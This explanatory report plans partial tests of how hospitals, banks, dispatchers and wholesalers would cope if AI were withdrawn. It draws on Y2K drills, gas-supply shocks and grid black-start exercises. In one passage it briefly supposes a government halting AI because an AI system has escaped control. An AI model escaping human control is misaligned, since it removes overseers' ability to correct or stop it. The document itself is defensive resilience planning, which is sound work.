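Normal output is 1, and *g* is the share of the usual gas supply still available. Gas normally accounts for a share α of spending, about 1 per cent in Germany. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily other things can replace gas, and 0 means they can't replace it at all. The first row of results below comes from the published paper, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

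| Cut in gas use | Output lost, no substitution | Output lost, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 41% | 41% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even a slight ability to substitute makes a 20 per cent cut quite mild, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the cut grows. Germany lost 41 per cent of its gas supply when Russian gas stopped. It avoided a cut that deep by buying more gas from other countries, equal to 33 per cent of its normal use. Norway supplied almost half of the extra gas, and other Europeans freed up gas by using less. Hamilton thought the most important reason for the mild outcome was that Germany didn't have to adjust alone.

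The German episode was therefore a partial withdrawal of gas, and even the optimists' formula gives no reason to expect a complete withdrawal to go well. The last row does not apply literally to AI, because countries functioned before they had chatbots, so losing all AI would not reduce output to zero. But if a region loses a fifth of its AI with little effect, that is little evidence about what would happen if it lost the rest.

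### Time to adapt, and the tools to do it

Substitution usually gets easier with time. A glassworks can't convert a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but one German firm managed it during the crisis. Bachmann's group advised Germany to start any embargo early, so that firms and households could use the summer to adjust. Households use far more gas in winter, so a spring cut-off would have left Germany months to prepare before demand peaked.

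Germany could probably have coped with less notice before Russian gas stopped. Sceptics argue that it managed only because it kept filling its gas stores until August. The stores were about 65 per cent full at the end of the winter, and Moll and colleagues calculated that they would still have been about 25 per cent full without the Russian gas that arrived after 1 April. A hospital without AI would lack such a reserve, because it cannot answer telephone calls months in advance.

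A total halt would also remove a tool that people now use to adapt. In 2001, controllers kept their radar and radios, and in 2022, managers looking for new suppliers kept all their usual software. During an AI halt, an official drafting emergency rules or an engineer redesigning a production line would have to work without AI, perhaps for the first time in years. The people who wrote Canada's six-hour regulations were used to writing regulations themselves. A department that has since handed most of its drafting to AI might be much slower.

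### When a partial test is too pessimistic

A partial test is most likely to overstate the danger if the total halt comes with plenty of notice. Offices could then postpone work, print forms and train staff, as airlines rearranged flights before Sky Shield. But organisers normally announce a test, while a government facing an escaped AI might give no warning, in which case the test would make the halt look easier than it would be.

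A partial test may overstate or understate the difficulty of a total halt, depending on how long the halt lasts. In the first few days, extra effort and public patience may make a total halt easier than the test suggests. Later, staff tire and the postponed work starts to matter. If the architects in the planning example merely delayed their 25 missing applications a day, 500 would be waiting after 20 working days. If applications then returned to 100 a day, the office would have no spare capacity to clear the backlog, even with its AI back. After several months, newly trained staff might make the work manageable again. The hardest period could therefore come after the first burst of effort and before the new staff are ready, and a one-day test would miss it.

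Substitutes help only if they still exist and don't depend on AI themselves. In November 2026, after stopping flights, the FAA switched off new routers and relied on 25-year-old equipment, according to a headline on Fortune's *Air Traffic* page. It could do this because it still had the old equipment. A region may have a similar advantage if it has kept its paper procedures and people who can use them, but not if it plans to borrow staff or AI from a neighbour.

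The remaining condition is whether demand can wait, which can differ within one hospital. During a regional test, a hospital might struggle with routine appointments that it would postpone in a national emergency, but its stroke patients would need treatment just as quickly in either case.

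## How can a partial test strain the links between sectors?

In an ordinary regional test, a hospital that runs short of typists can borrow some from the next county, so the test doesn't show what would happen if that county were short too. Organisers can put more strain on such links without withdrawing AI from the whole country, but they have to plan which sectors lose AI together, what outside help to block, how long to run the test and when to stop it early. Engineers solved parts of this problem while preparing computers for the year 2000 and practising how to restart a power grid after a total blackout.

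### Mapping what the fallbacks share

The organisers should first ask each organisation what it would do without AI and what that plan relies on. The four invented answers below show why.

| Organisation | Plan without AI | What the plan relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Typists write the letters, nurses keep a wall chart of beds | Temp agency, staff logins, telephones |
| Bank | Clerks check doubtful payments by hand | Temp agency, identity checks, cloud storage, telephones |
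| Ambulance dispatcher | Staff sort calls with printed cards | Telephones, radio, the hospital's bed count |
| Drug wholesaler | Pharmacies order by telephone | Telephones, bank payments |

Each plan is sensible on its own, but all four need telephone lines, and the hospital and the bank may be counting on the same temps. The organisers should also ask how long each organisation could last if something in the last column failed, because a one-day test won't reveal a link whose failure takes a week to cause problems.

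A drill on 9 April 1999 exposed a shared dependency of this kind in the North American power industry. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, so utilities practised working without some of their normal telephone and data links. About 200 large utilities took part, according to AEP (1999), which was one of them. *Testing backup communication systems between operators* (Donelan, 1999) reported that some emergency telephone numbers were wrong, a few backup systems didn't work, and the backup channels became congested. A utility could have found a wrong number by itself, but the congestion appeared because so many people used the backup channels at once.

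The map has to include outside suppliers. In 1999, auditors used "end-to-end testing" to mean checking that all the systems behind one important job work together. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999) puts three smaller tests first, of single pieces of software, then combinations of them, then whole systems. A companion GAO report adds that an end-to-end test should include systems that other organisations own. This is hard to do. In October 1999, less than three months before the Year 2000 deadline, GAO was still asking the US Defense Department for plans to test 31 critical communications systems end to end.

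Some sectors depend on each other to recover. Grid operators restart the grid after a blackout using a few power stations that can start without outside electricity. During a storm in December 2022, more than 150 of these generating units had outages, and 119 of them burned gas, according to NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025). The equipment that processes and delivers gas may itself need electricity, so a blackout could cut off the fuel needed to end it. Only three of the 11 regional coordinators in the study had a rule for how much backup fuel the units must have. A gas-burning unit could pass its own test on a mild day, when gas is flowing, and still fail if a blackout cut off its fuel. An AI map could contain similar circular dependencies. For example, a bank might need the telephone company to reach its customers,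 while the telephone company needed the bank to pay its relief staff.

### Choosing which sectors lose AI together

A regional test strains the links between local sectors, while a sectoral test strains the staff and suppliers that a whole industry shares. Organisers who can run only one large test have to choose between the two.

Wall Street's joint year-2000 test covered one sector across the country. Over six weekends in March and April 1999, the stock exchanges and almost 400 brokers, funds and service companies set their computers to dates around the New Year and made simulated trades with each other. The SEC (1999), the American securities regulator, put the cost at more than $100 million, or about $250,000 a participant. More than 97 per cent of almost 260,000 results came out as expected, and the participants found only four year-2000 errors.

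The test strained the links between brokers, exchanges and the companies that settle trades, which no broker could have done alone. It left out the supply of market prices, which the industry tested separately. WatersTechnology's *No Major Problems At The SIA/FIF Y2K Beta Test* reports that 57 providers and users took part in a trial in February before the main test in May. The firms could look for date errors safely at a weekend, because a date error in a program appears whether or not the customer is real. An AI test lacks that advantage, because an office without AI may fail when real customers keep ringing.

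The power industry held its own nationwide rehearsal on 9 September 1999, with 15,000 employees at 400 to 500 utilities, according to Kentucky Living's *Passing the Y2K Test* (1999). AEP again found minor communications problems. The drills simulated the loss of a power station or normal communications without cutting off any customers. Utilities also knew the date of the real event and planned to have extra staff over the New Year weekend, according to NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999). A government might have no advance notice of an AI halt.

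The best precedent for testing many links in one place is on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a series of seven exercises there and in the laboratory to practise restarting a grid during a cyberattack. *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*, by Sobczak (2018), describes the November 2018 exercise. The organisers cut a set of live 13.2-kilovolt wires off from the wider grid and split the participants into two fictional power companies. One company had to keep a derelict laboratory supplied with power whatever else happened, and three inflatable figures on electric fans showed whether it was succeeding. The organisers kept adding new attacks during the exercise.

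By the last exercise, in October 2020, three teams had to work out how to supply each other with power, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). One team's problems could therefore leave another without electricity. Staff from utilities and the National Guard also took over the new tools from the researchers who had built them. An AI test should likewise have ordinary staff run the fallbacks, because the person who wrote a hospital's emergency plan won't be there on every shift.

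The Plum Island exercises tested links between power companies but none with banks or hospitals. The island's working animal-disease laboratory stayed on a separate grid throughout. The Energy Department has continued the exercises under the name Liberty Eclipse. They now last five days and bring more than 300 people to the island each year, according to *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026).

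Withdrawing AI from all sectors in one region is the better choice if the main worry is coupling between sectors. The organisers can cover part of what this test misses with a national roll call, in which they telephone everyone on every region's relief list on the same morning and ask which job each person would go to. This exposes double counting and wrong phone numbers without switching off any AI.

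### Closing the region to outside help

A region under test has to manage without outside help that would disappear in a total halt. The organisers therefore need to block rival AI services as well as the usual ones, stop head offices elsewhere from taking over work, and ask neighbouring regions to refuse requests for staff. They can't block all outside help, because a patient may drive to a hospital in the next county and it would be wrong to turn her away. But they can count such patients and add their care to the work that the region failed to do.

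Shared reserves need different treatment, because a region would still get some help from them in a total halt. The organisers can let the other regions claim their shares on paper. In the invented country with ten regions, the region under test would then receive ten people from the pool instead of 40, leaving 70 people to do the work of 100. Each of the ten regions would have failed this version of the test, even though the other nine would have kept their AI throughout.

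A control team can simulate the rest of the country. When the hospital rings the national staffing line, someone on the team puts the call in a queue with simulated calls from nine other regions and answers when its turn comes. The team also sends requests to the live region, such as a neighbouring county asking for two ambulances. Because the simulated demand is based on guesses, the team should run a low and a high version. It can improve both with measurements from the live region. If that region needs 50% more staff than planned, the other nine would probably need more than planned too.

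The power industry already simulates large-scale emergencies in GridEx, an exercise that NERC holds every two years. In November 2025, more than 370 organisations practised their emergency plans at the same time, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They responded to hypothetical attacks, including a drone attack on equipment at a nuclear power station. Utility Dive reported that participants complained of conflicting guidance from government agencies on what utilities may legally do about drones. Discussion is a good way to find a gap like that without damaging equipment.

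An earlier GridEx discussion involved a widespread loss of landlines and mobile phones and examined how far power and telephone companies depend on each other, according to Utility Dive. Discussion tests such a link less well than a live shutdown does. In a discussion, an executive can say that the company would send a technician, and the exercise moves on. In a live regional test, somebody has to reach the technician, who may be reachable only by phone. An AI test could combine the two methods by having players in a GridEx-style exercise make demands on people who are actually working without AI. The next GridEx is due in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association (2026), which leaves time to add an AI outage to it.

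### Raising saturation in steps

It is sensible to start with one region and paper claims, but real people in a second region may do things that the control team didn't think of. The organisers can then withdraw AI from two regions together, and later from four. Wall Street also expanded its Y2K tests in steps. It held a trial with 28 firms in 1998, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Wall Street passes Y2K beta test*, before it invited almost 400.

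At each step, the organisers compare the result with what the smaller tests would predict. With AI withdrawn from one, two and three regions, a country might record 10, 20 and 30 late drug deliveries a day. If that trend continued, there would be 40 with four regions. If there are 70 instead, a shared reserve may have run out or the propagation rate may be rising, and the organisers should find out which before they go further. A steady increase up to four regions is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a sharper rise at seven.

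Regions and weeks differ, so one bent line could also be due to chance. Economists have a more careful way to measure how effects change with scale, called a randomised saturation design. Researchers first randomly assign each cluster of people, such as a town, a saturation, the share of its people who will receive some treatment. They then randomly choose which people in the cluster will receive it. This lets them compare treated people, their untreated neighbours, and people in clusters where nobody was treated. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) works out the statistics.

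Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used such a design to test a French scheme that helped young, educated people find work. They randomly set the share of eligible job seekers offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent in each of 235 local labour markets. After eight months, unemployed young people in the scheme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job than those outside it. But the gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no help. This displacement was worse where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the scheme had very little net benefit.

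A simpler trial could have misled the French government, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 40 of a town's 100 job seekers would find work without any scheme. The scheme helps 50 of the 100, and 23 of those find work, compared with 17 of the other 50. A trial that compares the two groups finds success rates of 46 and 34 per cent, so the scheme appears to raise the success rate by 12 percentage points. But 40 people have jobs, the same number as without the scheme. The helped job seekers only overtook the others, and they would lose that advantage if the government extended the scheme to everyone.

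In an AI test, the saturation would be the share of each town's offices that lose AI. Imagine that in towns at 75 per cent, offices without AI answer letters 15 hours late, while those that kept it are six hours late because they have taken on their neighbours' work. In towns where every office kept its AI, letters go out on time. A comparison within the first group of towns would put the cost of losing AI at nine hours. The comparison with the untouched towns puts it at 15, and the average for all offices in the 75 per cent towns is:

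average delay = 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 6 = 12.75 hours

In this design, Baird's group assumes that effects spread within a cluster but not between clusters. If the towns all borrow from one national pool, offices in the untouched towns may lose their relief staff too, and the measured harm from withdrawing AI will be too small. The calculations also assume that the average result depends on how many others receive the treatment, not on which ones. That may be reasonable for job seekers, but it matters a great deal whether the town's only bank is among the offices without AI.

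Baird and colleagues show that spreading clusters over several saturations also makes the simple comparison between treated and untreated people less precise. The French trial had 235 labour markets to spread, whereas the invented country has ten regions. Using towns instead would provide more clusters, but the test would miss whatever happens only when a whole region loses AI.

The organisers also have to work out the true saturation. The same paper mentions an experiment that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered its programme to 80 per cent of that sample, so the true saturation was 20 per cent. Likewise, if a quarter of a town's offices volunteer for an AI test and four-fifths of the volunteers lose AI, the town's saturation is 20 per cent, not 80.

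### Running long enough, and restarting

A test should last until stocks run down, staff tire and unfinished work starts to cause trouble elsewhere. For stocks, a little arithmetic gives the length:

days until empty = stock ÷ (daily use − daily deliveries)

A pharmacy that holds six days' supply of a medicine and receives only 70 per cent of what it uses will run out after 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 days. A one-week test would end with almost four days' supply left, so the pharmacy would pass, but anyone who had recorded the deliveries could predict the day it would run out.

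Few governments will run a live test for 20 days, but a shorter test can start from a scenario in which the outage is already well under way. The Plum Island exercise lasted seven days, according to Defense One (2018), but its scenario opened with parts of the American grid already down for a month and the backup batteries flat. An AI test could assume that the pharmacy's shelves are almost empty and put two weeks of imaginary applications ahead of the real ones at the planning office. Tiredness is harder to simulate, because the only reliable evidence of how people work on the sixth day comes from a shift that has really worked the previous five.

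The test should then include the restart, which is easy to rehearse badly. American rules require the owners of power stations designated to restart the grid to show that each one can start without outside power and energise a bus, a conductor that other equipment connects to. Some owners go further and use the first station to start the next one along the line. A 2018 study by FERC and NERC staff covered nine organisations in the power industry, one of which had found in such an extended test that its starting unit couldn't energise a transformer on the way, a problem the basic test would have missed. It solved the problem by starting at about 4 kilovolts instead of 13, which reduced the surge of current into the transformer.

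Even an extended test can miss a failure that occurs in a real emergency. After South Australia's blackout of September 2016, a power station started without outside help as planned but could not start its neighbour, because a circuit breaker between them tripped. In earlier successful tests, staff had connected the two stations before starting the first, so the voltage rose gradually. During the blackout, they connected them when the first was already at full voltage, which caused a much larger surge.

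The AI equivalent might be a hospital that always restores its login system before its note-taking software. If the national restart reverses that order, a few thousand doctors' notes could end up without an owner. Organisers should therefore set the national restart order first and make the regional tests follow it. They should also check what the restart itself relies on. FERC (2017) studied how operators would restore a grid without their usual control and monitoring software. According to DARPA's account of its programme, engineers in that position could spend weeks building models of the grid by hand.

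### Measuring the margin

Two dispatch rooms may both pass a test that requires them to answer emergency calls within 120 seconds. If the slowest answer took 20 seconds in one and 115 in the other, the first had 83 per cent of the limit to spare and the second had 4 per cent. For every service, the organisers should record the worst wait, the stock left, the overtime and how many people came from outside, and the level at which each would have meant failure.

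The control team can also measure the margin by making the test harder while it runs. Once a region has settled, the team withdraws one relief worker an hour until waits approach their limit, then sends them all back. A planning office that starts with 20 relief workers and struggles with 18 was close to failing, while one that still copes with 12 could spare eight for the hospital. The team can do this on a quiet afternoon in one region, without raising the saturation.

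Testers also need to record the cause of each failure, because a large test produces some failures unrelated to what it is testing. In the Wall Street test, up to 3 per cent of the expected results, or as many as 7,800, failed to appear as planned. According to ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999), year-2000 problems affected only 0.02 per cent of the transactions, or about 52. The rest presumably came from typing errors, misunderstandings and ordinary faults. Without a record of causes, the industry could have concluded that the year 2000 was a hundred times more dangerous than it was, or dismissed all 7,800 failures as noise.

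### Stopping rules and people at risk

Before the test begins, the organisers need to set the limits at which it will stop, and give the decision to stop it to someone who doesn't answer to them. After two expensive days, a manager who wants a result will find reasons to continue for another hour.

Setting the limits takes care because services have bad hours even in normal conditions. A dispatch room might take 200 emergency calls an hour and normally answer 2 per cent of them, or four calls, late. If the rule is to stop the test at ten late calls in an hour, chance alone would trigger it in fewer than 1 per cent of normal hours. But a three-day test contains 72 hours, so it has about a 42 per cent chance of being stopped by an ordinary bad hour. Raising the limit to 13 cuts that to less than 2 per cent, but then more callers have to wait before the test is stopped. For emergency calls,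 the organisers should accept the false alarms and repeat the test. For late planning letters, they can use the higher limit.

Patients need more protection than a stopping rule, which acts only after something has gone wrong. One method is to keep the AI running where the staff under test can't see it. During a colonoscopy, the doctor would search for growths unaided while a colleague in the next room watched the screen with the AI's markings. If the doctor missed a growth, the colleague would speak up before the examination ended. The patient would still benefit from the AI, and each interruption would count as a failure of the fallback. Unlike exempting the whole department, this would measure how well doctors work without AI. It requires a second doctor, so it suits small samples.

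The same idea works for staff. The relief workers a region would lose in a total halt can wait in a nearby building during the test. When the hospital can't manage without them, they go in, and the organisers record when the region would have failed. These must not be workers a neighbouring hospital is relying on that day.

Some people should stay out of the test altogether. A family that depends on a benefit payment arriving on Friday can't wait while a bank learns to check payments by hand, so the bank could practise on copies of those payments and send the real ones as usual. The organisers should tell the public beforehand, choose between equally suitable regions by lot so that the poorest don't always get the disruption, and offer compensation to small firms that lose business. In FERC's study, some participants brought in extra operators to manage the test so that the usual staff could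 focus on running the grid. A hospital also needs separate staff to manage the test, so that filling in the organisers' forms doesn't take nurses away from patients.

Firms may also refuse to take part if the results could embarrass them. FERC's team got frank answers from its nine participants partly by promising them anonymity. The organizers of an AI test could publish what failed and how to repair it without naming the bank, which would also give attackers less useful information.

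### A plan for ten regions and four sectors

The invented country has ten regions and four sectors: hospitals, banks, ambulance dispatchers and drug wholesalers. There are 1,023 possible sets of regions and 15 possible sets of sectors, so even if every region in a test lost the same sectors, there would be 1,023 × 15 = 15,345 different tests. If each region could lose different sectors, there would be more than a trillion. Testing every three weeks for a year would cover 18 of these combinations.

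| Tests | Regions without AI | Sectors without AI | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sector alone | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Each pair of sectors | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| All sectors | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Two regions together | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Four regions together | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The first ten tests show which sectors make each other's problems worse. Suppose the organisers count the urgent jobs that miss their deadline each day. The count is 4 when hospitals are tested alone, 3 for banks, 5 for dispatchers and 2 for wholesalers. If two sectors had no effect on each other, testing them together would give the sum of their separate counts. Testing hospitals and dispatchers together gives 15 instead of 9, so their link adds 6. The link between banks and wholesalers adds 4, and the one between hospitals and wholesalers adds 2. The other three pairs add nothing.

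This gives a forecast for the eleventh test, in which all four sectors lose AI:

expected misses = (4 + 3 + 5 + 2) + (6 + 4 + 2) = 26

If the real number is 40, the extra 14 must come from chance or from combinations of three or four sectors. For instance, when the bank freezes payments, the wholesaler might deliver on credit as long as someone at the hospital rings to confirm the order. That arrangement survives any test of two sectors but breaks down when the hospital is also too busy to ring. The plan has no tests of exactly three sectors, so the organisers would have to trace the missed jobs one by one to find which combination was responsible.

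They should spread these eleven tests over several regions, because people in a region that did them all would be tired and unusually well practised by the end. However, differences between regions could then be mistaken for differences between sectors. Repeating one of the tests in a second region would give some idea of how much the regions differ.

The next five tests cover pairs of regions, of which there are 45. If the organisers drew five pairs by lot and all of them passed, the result would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with as many as 19 of the 45 pairs failing. The organisers can improve on this by using the map to choose regions that share a hospital group, a telephone exchange or a relief pool. Since the map will have gaps, it would be reasonable to choose three pairs from the map and two by lot.

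The plan tests two of the 210 possible sets of four regions. During those two tests, the control team plays the other six regions and makes their claims on the shared reserves, so the four live regions experience something close to national demand. The tests can't show whether people in the six simulated regions would behave as the team assumed. The plan also never withdraws AI from more than four regions at once, which leaves out 638 of the 1,023 possible sets, including the set of all ten. If the results depart from a straight line at two regions, the organisers should cancel the four-region tests and spend the remaining tests finding the cause.

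### Could the test cause the failure it is looking for?

The more a test strains the links between sectors, the more it can reveal, but the more likely it is to disrupt services that people rely on. The power industry has argued about this trade-off for years. Every participant in FERC's study that had used one power station to start another said it had learned something valuable. But some owners of the second station refused to take part for fear of damage, and one organisation had to stop its test just short of that station. Others could not have run the test without cutting off customers. The study recommended extended tests where feasible but did not recommend making them compulsory. It judged that the costs outweighed the benefits and that compulsory tests could lead owners to withdraw their power stations from restart plans.

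That was a reasonable decision about power stations, and it suggests that a government should begin its AI tests with willing regions. But organisations that volunteer will tend to be better prepared. In FERC's study, those that ran extended tests generally had grids where the tests disturbed few or no customers. Someone still has to examine the places where testing is difficult, even if only with a map and a simulation.

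The danger of a strong test depends mainly on whether help can arrive before harm occurs. A planning office falls behind over days, and its managers can restore the AI at any time. A dispatch room can get into trouble within minutes, so it needs relief staff in the building and a strict limit. Card payments and the power grid can fail faster than any organiser could call off a test, so the live part of their tests should stay well below the expected limits and a simulation should cover the rest. If a test involves stopping data centres, they should ramp down gradually.

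Relief staff next door make the test safer but less realistic. A ward sister who can see them may take fewer precautions than she would in a full shutdown, or call for help sooner. The organisers could reduce this effect by not telling her how many relief staff there are, though she should know that they exist.
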